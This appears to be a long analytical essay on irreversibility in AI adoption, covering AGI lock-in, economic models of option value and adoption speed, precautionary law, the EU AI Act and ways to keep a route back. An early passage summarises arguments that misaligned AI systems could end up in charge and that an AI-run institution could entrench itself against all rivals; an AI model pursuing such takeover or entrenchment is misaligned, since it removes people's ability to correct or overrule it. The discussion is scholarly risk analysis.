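In all these scenarios, a determined and powerful enough group could still reverse the change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that even such a group could lose this ability. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They claim that people with AGI could build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They use "lock-in" to mean an event after which far fewer long-term futures remain likely, which covers much more than a technology staying in use.

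Older institutions changed partly because later generations reinterpreted what the founders wanted. An AGI institution could keep its goals in an artificial mind and ask that mind about each new case. Storing several copies would protect the mind from decay. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of going wrong between two checks, a majority vote among three copies gives the wrong digit about once in 3,400 checks, and a vote among five does so about once in 100,000. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would store them far apart.

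Governments have also fallen because a leader died or the soldiers changed sides. AI systems do not age, and an institution could regularly reset them to an earlier, tested version. It could staff its army and police with AI systems that share its goals. If it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from forming.

Such a loss would be truly irreversible even if people wanted to govern themselves and remembered how. Reversing it would require a person or state outside the institution with the power to overrule it, but none would exist, and the institution would prevent one from arising.

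Finnveden and colleagues argue only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They describe an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and arm, and they consider disagreement among those powers a larger obstacle than the expense. Ordinary dependence on AI would not create such an institution, but it would remove one protection against it by making human officials and soldiers unnecessary.

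They do offer one general reason to expect some form of permanent stability. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it can never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, for example, the probability is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000. But nobody knows the yearly chance, and it need not stay fixed, because people who recognised the danger could lower it.

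Several technical steps are also uncertain. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues expect that people would probably solve this problem given enough time and effort. If it remains unsolved while AI keeps advancing, they think AI systems with unintended goals would probably end up in charge, rather than people.

An AI system's goals might also drift as it learns. Human values seem to be mixed up with everything else a person knows, and new experiences sometimes change them. To prevent this drift, the institution could have untouched copies of the original system check the others, or forbid any line of thought that might cause doubt. In the extreme case, it could halt technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this part of their argument than of the parts about storing goals or defending against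 rivals.

No civilisation has had much central control over its values so far, and cultural change might continue even among AI systems that began with the right goals. The evidence on ageing rulers is also mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Removing one cause of collapse may therefore achieve little while the others remain.

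Leaders who feared rapid change could establish permanent control without planning to at the start. They might first secure enough stability for a few decades, then extend it as the technology improved. Each extension would seem modest compared with what was already in place, so opponents might not recognize their last chance to act.

Finnveden and colleagues see possible good uses for the same methods. An institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, and could protect people's power to reverse its other decisions. Its founders would have to choose these sources carefully, because people might never be able to add one the founders left out.

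## How reversibility changes the decision to adopt

A permanent decision can't be revised as people learn more. Adopting AI in a hospital or an industry is rarely permanent, but if it would be hard to reverse, the people deciding have a similar reason to wait until they know more. Economists can put a value on waiting, and since 2023 several have used this approach to study how fast society should adopt AI. They disagree, largely because they make different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is harmful.

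### The value of waiting for information

Quasi-option value goes back to Arrow and Fisher's 1974 paper on natural areas. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Planners often compare options by replacing uncertain values with their averages. Henry proved that this leads them to choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average results.

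For example, suppose a road would be worth 10 in each of two periods. The forest in its way is worth either 0 or 18 per period, with equal probability, and the planners will learn which at the end of the first period. Building the road now yields 20, and keeping the forest for both periods yields 18 on average. But planners who keep the forest for the first period can choose again. They get 9 on average in the first period. In the second, they keep the forest if it is worth 18 and otherwise build the road, which gives them 14 on average. Their average total is 23, so they should wait.

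If no information were coming, planners who waited would still build the road in the second period and get 19. The difference of 4 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Building at once would be justified only if the road were worth more than 12 per period, or more than 9 if no information were coming.

Whether to build now or wait depends on the cost of reversal. If the planners could restore the forest at no cost in the second period, building at once would give them 10 in the first period and 14 in the second, which is better than waiting. If restoring it cost 2, building at once and waiting would be equally good. At 8 or more, restoration would never be worth paying for, and the planners should decide as if the forest could not be restored.

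### A sector that may be unable to switch back

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster happens, the new technology does damage every year in each sector that still uses it. A sector that has adopted the new technology is permanently stuck with it with probability η, and can otherwise return to the old one.

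The paper's example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after everyone could see that they harmed learning. This would be a practical irreversibility, since schools taught without them until a few years ago, but the paper's model assumes that a sector stuck with a technology stays stuck forever.

A risk-neutral planner adopts the new technology in a sector if

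*N* − *O* > *h*η[*O*/(ρ − *g*) + (*D* − *N*)/(ρ − *G*)].

Here *O* and *N* are the yearly outputs of the old and new technologies, *D* is the yearly damage after a disaster, and *h* is the chance of a disaster in the coming year. The discount rate is ρ, and the two technologies improve at rates *g* and *G*. The left side is what the sector gains each year by adopting. The brackets contain everything it loses if it gets stuck, and η multiplies that entire loss.

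Suppose a sector produces 1 a year with the old technology and 1.2 with the new one, which does damage of 2.4 a year after a disaster. The yearly chance of disaster is 2%, the discount rate is 5%, and the growth rates are 1% for the old technology and 3% for the new. A sector stuck with the new technology after a disaster gives up the old output, which has a present value of 1/0.04, or 25. It also makes a net loss that starts at 1.2 a year and grows at 3%, with a present value of 1.2/0.02, or 60. If a disaster were certain to leave the sector stuck, the 2% chance of losing 85 would be an expected loss of 1.7 a year, against a gain from adopting of only 0.2. Adoption is therefore worthwhile only if η, the chance that the sector cannot leave the new technology, is below 0.2/1.7, or about 0.12.

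A costly reversal is much easier to accept. If the sector could always switch back for a single payment, adoption would be worthwhile as long as that payment was below 10, or ten years of the old output, because a 2% yearly chance of paying 10 has an expected cost of 0.2 a year. The model favors reversible adoption by assuming that a sector that can switch back does so immediately and suffers no damage. Real users may take years to notice the harm and longer to leave.

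Waiting helps because every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. Suppose the 2% comes from a 40% chance that the new technology is dangerous and, if it is, a 5% chance each year that a disaster happens. A sector with an η of 0.5 should then wait about 15 years before adopting. By that time, the chance that the technology is dangerous will have fallen to about 24%, and its advantage over the old technology will have grown.

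Faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. If the new technology improved by 4% a year, the losses of a stuck sector would grow faster, and the highest acceptable η would drop from 0.12 to 0.07. Faster progress also increases the yearly gain over time, but Acemoglu and Lensman show that the larger gain can outweigh the growing losses only at first.

The working-paper version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), gives a numerical example for the whole economy. The old technology improves by 2% a year, half of the sectors that adopt the new technology would be unable to switch back, and the initial probability that the new technology is dangerous is 20%. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling the median estimate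 of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they say the true values of their parameters are hugely uncertain, so these figures are not a forecast of when AI will be fully adopted.

Companies left to themselves would adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. If the company in the example above bore half the damage, or 1.2 a year, it would adopt at any η below 0.4. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing use of the technology in each sector, with a higher tax in sectors more likely to get stuck with it. Where governments cannot set a separate tax for each sector, they could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely.

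### When people learn about harm only by using the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone adopts the technology. They do this mainly for simplicity, though they also argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls learning that doesn't depend on adoption "lab learning". He says it works for medicines and building materials, but less well for products that change how people behave. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and have wider effects only after its release.

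In his own model, people learn whether AI is harmful by using it. There are two periods, and AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is harmful, the chance that people notice by the end of the first period equals the share of full adoption they have reached. Full adoption is certain to reveal the harm, half adoption reveals it half the time, and without any adoption the harm goes unnoticed.

Suppose that in each period full use brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. If nobody could learn more about whether AI is harmful, adoption would be worthwhile whenever μ, the probability that it is, was below one third.

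If people can learn whether AI is harmful and can also withdraw it freely, full adoption gives 1 − 3μ on average in the first period. In the second, people keep AI only if it has proved harmless, which adds 0.9(1 − μ). The total is 1.9 − 3.9μ, so full adoption is worthwhile if μ is below about 0.49. At μ = 0.4, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.54 in the second, so it should adopt AI partly to find out whether AI is harmful.

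If people can expand the use of AI but never reduce it, the calculation changes. Let *x* be the share of full use in the first period. If no harm appears, people move to full use in the second, and otherwise they stay at *x*. The expected total is

0.9(1 − 3μ) + (1 − 1.2μ)*x* − 1.8μ*x*².

The last term is the loss when people discover the harm and cannot withdraw. The best *x* is (1 − 1.2μ)/(3.6μ), capped at 1. Full adoption is therefore best when μ is below about 0.21, and partial adoption is best when μ is between about 0.21 and 0.37. The best share is still 41% when μ is about 0.37, but above that value the expected total is negative, so people should not adopt AI at all.

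| Probability that AI is harmful | Best first-period use if reversible | Best first-period use if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 78% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 46% |
| 0.45 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 0% | 0% |

These values come from solving for the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 draft. Some of the draft's formulas do not follow from those payoffs. The one for reversible adoption has a minus sign instead of a plus, which would raise the limit from 0.49 to 0.90. The error does not affect his main point, repeated in the published version (Gans 2025), that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

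*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, says that the precautionary argument reverses and favors faster adoption when harms show only in real use. In the paper's example, this is true of reversible adoption. When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn slows adoption for μ between 0.21 and 0.33 and speeds it up only for μ between 0.33 and 0.37.

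Gans's result also depends on harm appearing soon enough. If full use revealed the harm only half the time in the first period, the limit for reversible adoption would fall from 0.49 to 0.40. A profession that stops training beginners may not notice the shortage of experts for 20 years, so it would learn little about that danger from its first decade of using AI.

Small trials can sometimes reveal harm without widespread use, as the Turkish school experiment did with fewer than a thousand pupils. If a cheap trial were certain to reveal any harm, holding it first and adopting AI only if it proved harmless would give society an expected payoff of 0.63 at μ = 0.3, compared with 0.28 for adopting irreversibly and learning from use. But a trial in one school cannot show what happens to a profession when all its employers stop hiring beginners.

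In the commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepts that AI's consequences will probably be hard to reverse and recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a similar policy in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A regulator either releases an algorithm immediately or first tests it in a sandbox, a restricted trial, and then releases or withdraws it. They argue that taxes alone would not achieve the best result, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each developer expects.

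### Paying to keep a way back

With the same numbers, at μ = 0.3, society can expect 0.73 if adoption is reversible and 0.28 if it is not, so being able to withdraw is worth 0.45, nearly half of one period's full benefit. Society should therefore be willing to give up to that much to make AI reversible before adopting it. Apprenticeships or regular work without AI might be ways to do this, provided that they actually preserve the ability to go back.

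Gans suggests other investments of this kind. Governments could fund alternative designs for AI systems, so that regulators have something to switch to if the dominant design proves harmful. He cites research by Bryan on nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped the later technology at the expense of safety and efficiency. He also proposes a digital library of existing records with time stamps that nobody can alter, so that people could show that a document predates a forgery.

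Measures that reduce the damage a technology causes, such as better cyber-security, make adoption safer, but they also make early warning less valuable. In Gans's model of reversible adoption, a society that has invested heavily in these measures has less reason to adopt quickly in order to learn.

Individual firms face some of the same choices. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), written from an investment firm, compares deploying AI now, running a pilot and waiting. A company that deploys cannot recover the cost, and its system may benefit only partly from later improvements in AI. A pilot earns nothing at first, but staff learn how to use the technology.

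Suppose AI would earn a company 1 this year and either 1 or 3 next year, with equal probability, and deploying it costs 1.5. Money earned next year is again worth 0.9 times as much as money earned this year. If a system installed now gets only a fifth of any improvement, deploying now is worth 0.58. Waiting is worth 0.675, because the company can stay out if AI does not improve. A pilot that costs 0.1 and makes staff a fifth more productive with AI is worth 0.845. But if the system gets half of the improvement, deploying now is worth 0.85, slightly more than the pilot.

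A company therefore has reason to adopt earlier if the system is modular, because it can replace the parts one at a time. Tewari's model leaves out competition between firms and the knowledge staff may lose, so it describes a company's dependence on its software better than its dependence on AI itself.

### Technology speed limits

An AI company may know more about its technology than regulators do, which further complicates regulation. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting, but can never scale back down. The company is also more willing to take risks than society would like, either because others bear some of the harm or because it would gain disproportionately from success.

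They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast she would scale up if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information. She changes the cap as she learns more from the company's use of the technology or from the passage of time. The company pays no tax or penalty as long as it stays below the cap.

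Their first theorem shows that no other rule they consider, including taxes, has a better worst-case guarantee. This holds whatever extra information the company has and for any degree of extra risk-taking the model allows. The company may know nothing the regulator doesn't, in which case no rule can do better than the path she would choose herself.

It is harder to show that a speed limit never does worse than that path. If the company goes as fast as the limit allows, it follows her path. If it goes more slowly despite being more willing to take risks, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society is at least as well off as on her path.

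Gans's irreversible case gives a rough illustration. At μ = 0.3, a regulator would cap first-period use at 59% and lift the cap in the second period only if no harm had appeared. Without the cap, a company that bore half the damage would go straight to full use. But if it privately learned that AI was harmful, it would stop on its own, because its share of the damage (1.5) is more than the benefit (1).

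The second theorem concerns a regulator who cannot promise to keep to a policy. Other rules may offer the same guarantee at the start, but she would later have a reason to replace them with a better one. A company that foresaw this could adjust its behaviour to influence the new rule. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that keeps the guarantee and never gives her a reason to change it. This is useful for governments, which can rarely bind their successors.

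Both theorems are about the worst case, so a regulator who knew what a company had learned might do better on average with another rule. The regulator must also be able to measure how far the company has scaled up and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor compliance. They also assume irreversibility from the start. If people could withdraw part of the technology, the regulator's own path would probably be faster and the speed limit higher.

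Adopting a technology slowly can be useful even if nobody learns anything, because it gives legislators time to write laws and researchers time to develop protections. Koh and Sanguanmoo add this to the model by assuming that a harmful technology can become safe over time, but is less likely to do so when it is already widely used.

### Irreversible costs of caution

Delay canFirst cause irreversible losses too. If a hospital waits five years to adopt software that would have caught more cancers, adopting it later does not help the patients who died in the meantime. In Acemoglu and Lensman's condition, such losses are the yearly gain of 0.2 that a sector gives up by waiting. A sector that delays usually loses the benefits from the years it waits, but one that gets stuck can lose much more because its losses continue indefinitely.

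This difference is smaller if delay makes later adoption harder, for example because research teams break up or investors move their money elsewhere. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. Even the prospect of stricter rules can therefore reduce innovation, although the lost inventions might not have been safe or useful.

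Precautions can also involve spending that cannot be recovered. Pindyck (1990) points out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that firms often cannot undo an investment but can postpone it until they know more. The same applies to a regulator's laboratory or a hospital's backup system, so quasi-option value favours delaying such precautions.

Suppose a hospital could train a reserve team to read scans without AI. There is an even chance that the AI will fail badly in two years, which would cost 10 unless the team is ready. Training the team now costs 4, and a rushed course next year would cost 6. If the hospital will learn nothing more about the risk by next year, it should train the team now, because 4 is less than the expected loss of 5. If it will know by next year whether the AI will fail, it should wait, because it has a one-in-two chance of needing the rushed course, so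 waiting has an expected cost of only 3.

The hospital is less cautious because it may get more information later. This is reasonable only if the later course is possible and costs less than 8. If the last people able to teach the skill are about to retire, the hospital should train the team now.

The prospect of learning more later can also weaken the case for caution. Arrow and Fisher's result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a road, or for benefits that rise at a constant rate with the amount committed. When people choose how much to commit and each further step is worth less than the last, expecting better information later may justify committing either more or less now. In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein gave a mathematical condition that determines which is justified in some of these cases.

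In 1997 Alistair Ulph and David Ulph found that even a simple model of global warming need not satisfy Epstein's condition. People who expect to learn how bad warming will be can plan to cut emissions sharply if the news is bad, so they may have less reason to cut them today. This plan works only if a later cut is enough. Extra caution becomes worthwhile if people would later want to remove greenhouse gases from the air but could not.

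*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. The case fails if people are very unwilling to accept uneven consumption over time, but it holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more freedom to act on it. A profession can use bad news about AI to change course if it still has people who can work without AI; otherwise, it may only be able to confirm its mistake.

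## Irreversibility in precautionary rules and risk assessment

Officials often have to decide about a technology before anyone can estimate the probabilities that economic models need. Many treaties and laws give them a simpler rule, under which a threat of irreversible harm justifies acting on weaker evidence. The rule is hard to apply because few of these texts explain what "irreversible" means.

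### Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration

Governments adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* in June 1992. Under its Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". According to GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, this was the first global codification of the precautionary approach, the idea that governments should anticipate environmental harm instead of waiting for proof.

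Principle 15 rules out only one reason for delay, that the science is unsettled. A government can still refuse a measure because it costs more than it is worth, and each state is to apply the precautionary approach according to its capabilities.

The word "or" in "serious or irreversible damage" makes the precautionary principle broad. It covers serious damage that people could repair and, read literally, permanent damage that is trivial. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but does not call for special precautions.

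In American law, irreversibility can trigger a duty to provide information. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed project would involve. Sunstein recounts an opinion in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, explained that agencies must do this early because officials are reluctant to tear down what they have nearly finished building. An agency that starts a road before studying its effects may therefore never reconsider it, even though a crew could remove the road in a few weeks.

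### Reversibility in the EU's rules on AI

Article 7 of the *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) governs how the European Commission may extend the list of high-risk uses of AI, which includes software for screening job applicants. Companies that supply high-risk systems have extra duties. Before adding a use, the Commission must weigh eleven criteria, including whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical solutions available, and how far people depend on the outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out.

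The article also provides that outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. But the Commission may add a use only if it poses a risk of this kind, so the reversibility criterion will give the same result in almost every case and can hardly help the Commission distinguish between candidates. For example, a discriminatory rejection that an employer could withdraw the next day and a fatal dose of medicine both count as not easily reversible.

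Article 7 also covers what happens to the people an AI system affects, but not whether a hospital could return to working without the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended much of the act in July 2026, left the article unchanged.

Irreversibility appears again in the act's definition of a serious incident, which includes "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. This is narrower than Principle 15 because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. Nearly all power cuts end, so a literal reader might exclude a month-long one unless it also caused a death or another listed harm. The act does not define "irreversible". It defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so permanence can presumably count only as part of severity.

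The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the EU's code for general-purpose AI, comes closer to defining irreversibility. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk, meaning risks from the most capable models that could spread widely. An appendix lists features that help make a risk systemic, including being difficult or impossible to reverse. This covers both lasting changes that take extraordinary effort or resources to repair and those that nobody can ever repair.

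This wording puts costly reversal and true irreversibility in one class. That is reasonable for deciding which risks a company should study, but the company needs to separate them when it chooses what to do. The code also requires companies to always assess four named risks, including loss of control over AI, so this wording matters mainly for other risks.

According to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies must report within two days if their model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Engineers may not know by then whether they can repair the damage. An estimate of when service will return would be easier to give and more useful to the authorities.

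### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein objects that irreversibility lacks a definition, and he also argues that whether an act is irreversible depends on how people describe it. Because time runs one way, any act, including doing nothing, is irreversible if described narrowly enough. A government can tear up a highway it built in May, but it can never use the land for something else that May. Postponing an oil project in Alaska for five years is also irreversible, since nobody will have the oil in those years.

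Precautions can themselves create lasting hazards. A country that burns less coal, for example, may build more nuclear power stations, which produce long-lived waste. Sunstein concludes in *Paralyzing Principle* that a fully consistent precautionary principle would forbid every option, including inaction.

Sunstein therefore proposes two narrower meanings of irreversibility. The first relies on option value, which is close to the quasi-option value that Arrow and Fisher identified. Sunstein cites Fisher's three conditions for it: the costs and benefits must be uncertain, people must expect to learn more, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible. Society should then pay something extra to keep its options open. The amount depends on the case, and Sunstein admits that nobody has an algorithm for calculating it.

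This version sets aside most trivial cases. For example, someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, but is unlikely to learn anything later that would make the loss important. This version also allows for irreversible losses from both waiting and acting early, because an official can compare the value of each.

Option value gives no reason to prevent a permanent loss that everyone can foresee. Suppose biologists know that draining a marsh will wipe out a species of frog. If planners have nothing more to learn about the frog or the marsh, waiting has no option value, and any case for saving the frog has to rest on what the frog itself is worth.

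Sunstein's second meaning covers such losses. He argues that some goods are incommensurable with money, meaning that people value them differently from cash and that nothing else can replace them. He does not claim that they are infinitely valuable. People will pay only a limited amount to protect a beach or an endangered animal.

Some US appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable, which made it easier to obtain an order stopping a project. They made an exception when the order itself would cause such damage, for example by closing a logging road that workers needed to remove diseased trees. The Supreme Court rejected the presumption in 1987 but also said that money can seldom make up for environmental injury.

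The second meaning only partly answers the objection. Trivial things can be unique too, so people still have to decide which unique things are worth protecting. Sunstein accepts that no particular policy follows from this meaning. Officials can still use the two meanings to work out what to look for. A profession's ability to work without AI mostly has option value, because the need for it depends on how reliable AI turns out to be. Place names that farmers have never written down fit the second meaning better because, like the frog, they are unique.

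### Losses that humanity could never recover from

Researchers on existential risk treat the permanent loss of humanity's potential as a separate class of harm. In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but both philosophers also include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a terrible regime that never ends.

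They set these losses apart partly because of their size. Both draw on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and their descendants might live for millions of years.

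The other reason is that people cannot learn from an existential catastrophe. After an air crash, investigators look for the cause and regulators change the rules, but no one would be left to do this after human extinction. People therefore have to prevent extinction without having learned from an earlier one.

The argument can give great weight to small changes in risk. Bostrom calculates that if 10,000 trillion people could live on Earth in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save an expected 100 million lives. Critics object to counting people who may never exist, and to multiplying an enormous number by a tiny probability that nobody can measure. Someone who agrees with them still has a strong reason to prevent extinction, because it would kill everyone alive today.

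Ord and Bostrom do not distinguish between reasons why recovery is impossible. A terrible regime that people lacked the power to remove would be irreversible only in practice, but if it lasted forever, it would waste humanity's potential as surely as a loss that nobody could repair even in principle.

The size of such a loss depends on how likely people are to escape it. With a 1% chance each year, they will wait 100 years on average. With an annual chance of one in a million, they would spend an average of about 632,000 of the next million years under the regime. In that case, an assessor should rate the harm as almost as severe as a permanent one.

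If a loss is truly irreversible, all spending should go on prevention, since nothing helps afterwards. If it is only practically irreversible, people can also prepare for a chance to reverse it that they cannot create themselves, as the Baltic states' diplomats abroad did during the Soviet occupation.

Few forms of dependence on AI come close to this class. Ord thinks people would probably recover even from a worldwide collapse of civilisation, so a profession that had forgotten how to work without AI would not qualify.

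### Calling a loss final too soon, or too late

An official who treats a costly reversal as final may reject a technology that is worth having. Sometimes the people who lose most are ones the official did not have in mind. Sunstein notes that some risks of genetic engineering are irreversible, but that poor countries would probably gain the most from it, so much of the loss from a ban would fall on them.

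Mistaking a costly reversal for an impossible one also discourages people from leaving a technology after they have adopted it. Managers who believe that their doctors can never regain a skill will not pay for retraining, and once the doctors who could have taught it retire, the skill can no longer be regained.

The opposite mistake is to assume that people can always repair the damage later. Tasmania legally protected the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, in July 1936. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo 59 days later. People also misjudge how long recovery takes when it is possible. When Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992, ministers expected the closure to last two years, but it lasted until 2024.

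Sunstein's general argument for waiting is that future generations will almost certainly be richer and know more than people do now. Spending heavily on precautions today might even leave them less money to deal with the harm. The argument applies well to costly reversals, but money and science do little to restore something that left no trace.

Both mistakes can come from rounding the same estimate. Suppose a profession will lose a skill unless it pays for a training programme. There is a 10% chance that the loss would be permanent and cost 50, and a 90% chance that the profession could rebuild the skill for 2. The expected cost is 6.8, so the programme is worth buying at 5 but not at 30. An assessor who rounds the 10% down to zero and writes "reversible" expects a cost of 2 and rejects the programme at 5. An assessor who rounds it up to 100% and writes "irreversible" expects a cost of 50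 and buys the programme at 30.

### What to record instead of a yes or no

An assessor could avoid this by keeping a fuller record, like the one below for an imaginary hospital that uses AI to read scans. The assessor asks what it would take for staff to read all the scans without AI.

| | At adoption | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restore | Same day | 18 months |
| Cost | Overtime pay | £3 million |
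| Residual capability | 20 doctors who read scans unaided every week | 6 doctors who used to, and the old training files |
| Who would have to act | Head of department | Hospital board and the government, which funds training places |
| Time before patients suffer | 1 day | 1 day |
| Last test | Last month | Never |

An assessor using a yes-or-no form would write "reversible" in both years. The fuller record shows that reversal would now take longer than the time available, and that the head of department can no longer order it alone. It also shows that losing any of the six doctors who can still teach the others would make matters worse.

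The record should give ranges where the assessor is unsure, and somebody should update it when staff leave. The person listed as responsible has to know this and accept the task. A hospital that has just bought an expensive system has a motive to be optimistic about how easily it could stop using it, so the date of the last test may be the most informative entry.

### Collingridge's case for correctable technologies

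In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge concluded from his dilemma of control that people can make later reversal easier by choosing a different technology at the start. He did not expect forecasters to foresee the harms of a new technology, so he advised decision-makers to assume they would make mistakes and to prefer technologies that let them notice those mistakes early and correct them quickly and cheaply.

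Suppose a country expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity in ten years. It can build one large power station for 10 billion, or ten small ones, one after another, for 1.2 billion each. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost 12 billion in total. If demand turns out to be only 400 megawatts, the country can stop after four small stations and pay 4.8 billion, while the large one would still have cost 10 billion. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of the lower demand is more than about 28%.

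In this example, following Collingridge's advice costs the country 2 billion more whenever the forecast is right. Correctable technologies may also work less well than their rivals.

Flexibility can even be harmful. Sunstein discusses "precommitment value", the benefit of limiting one's own future choices, as a country does when it adopts a constitution. A government that can easily drop its rules on AI may do so under pressure from lobbyists, and companies that expect this have less reason to comply. It may therefore be wise to make a technology easy to withdraw, but make the rules that keep it so hard to repeal.

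### Practice without automation

Airlines have more experience than most employers of maintaining workers' skills in tasks that machines can also do. In January 2013, after finding an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued non-binding guidance encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable.

A simulator experiment published in 2014 by Stephen Casner and colleagues suggests that pilots need to practise other skills besides flying by hand. The 16 airline pilots tested could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. The sample was small, and the experiment did not test whether extra practice would have helped.

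Nobody knows how much the guidance changed what pilots do. In 2016 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. A hospital that required a fixed share of work to be done without AI, as in the rule Park and colleagues simulated, would have to keep better records. It would also have to include diagnosis and planning in the practice, since those skills may fade before a doctor's handling of the equipment does.

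### Archives and retained staff

An archive works best if the stored object contains everything needed for restoration. ICARDA, an agricultural research centre then based near Aleppo, Syria, had sent duplicates of its seeds to the vault on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen. After war cut the centre off from its own collection, it withdrew some of the duplicates in 2015 and grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, which the growers could do without knowing how the plants had been bred. It returned fresh seeds to the vault in 2017.

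NASA kept extensive records of the F-1, the engine that powered the first stage of its Moon rockets, but the drawings did not show the adjustments that builders had made by hand to each engine. About forty years later, young engineers who wanted to understand the F-1 took a stored engine apart, scanned the pieces and test-fired one of its components. They learned things from the surviving engines that were not in the paper records. An organisation replacing people with AI could similarly keep worked examples, including failed attempts and corrections, along with its manuals.

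Keeping experienced staff preserves what archives miss, but it means paying people during years when there is little for them to do. By the time Britain ordered the Astute class of nuclear submarines in 1997, work had run down after the previous class and the shipyard at Barrow had lost most of its workforce. The first boat was nearly five years late, and the yard needed help from designers at Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. Lost experience was only one cause. The yard was also using new design software, and the government had given the contractor more responsibility.

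Britain could get help because an ally had kept its own submarine designers at work. Countries or professions might reduce the cost of retaining experts by sharing a smaller group of them. But if each country or profession expects another to keep the experts, none will.

### Exit clauses

A contract can make it easier to leave a supplier. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud computing services a right to switch. Providers may require at most two months' notice, and the normal transition period is 30 days. From January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. EU rules also require banks and other financial firms to make and test plans for leaving the technology suppliers they rely on for important functions.

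Making it easier to switch suppliers can also help customers who don't switch. Until 1993, American businesses that changed telephone company had to give up their toll-free numbers. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T lowered its margins on contracts with toll-free services as the end of this restriction approached.

Exit clauses do little to reduce dependence on AI in general, because a customer who leaves one supplier may then rely on another's model. To reduce that dependence, a contract would need other guarantees, such as a hospital's right to switch the software off without paying a penalty so that staff can practice working without it.

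### Rehearsed withdrawal

The most direct evidence that people can leave a technology is a temporary exit. The electricity grids of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania remained synchronised with Russia's long after independence, so operators in Moscow controlled their frequency. Lithuania disconnected its grid for about ten hours in April 2023 to check that it could run alone. In February 2025 all three grids left the Russian system, ran on their own for about a day and then joined the continental European grid.

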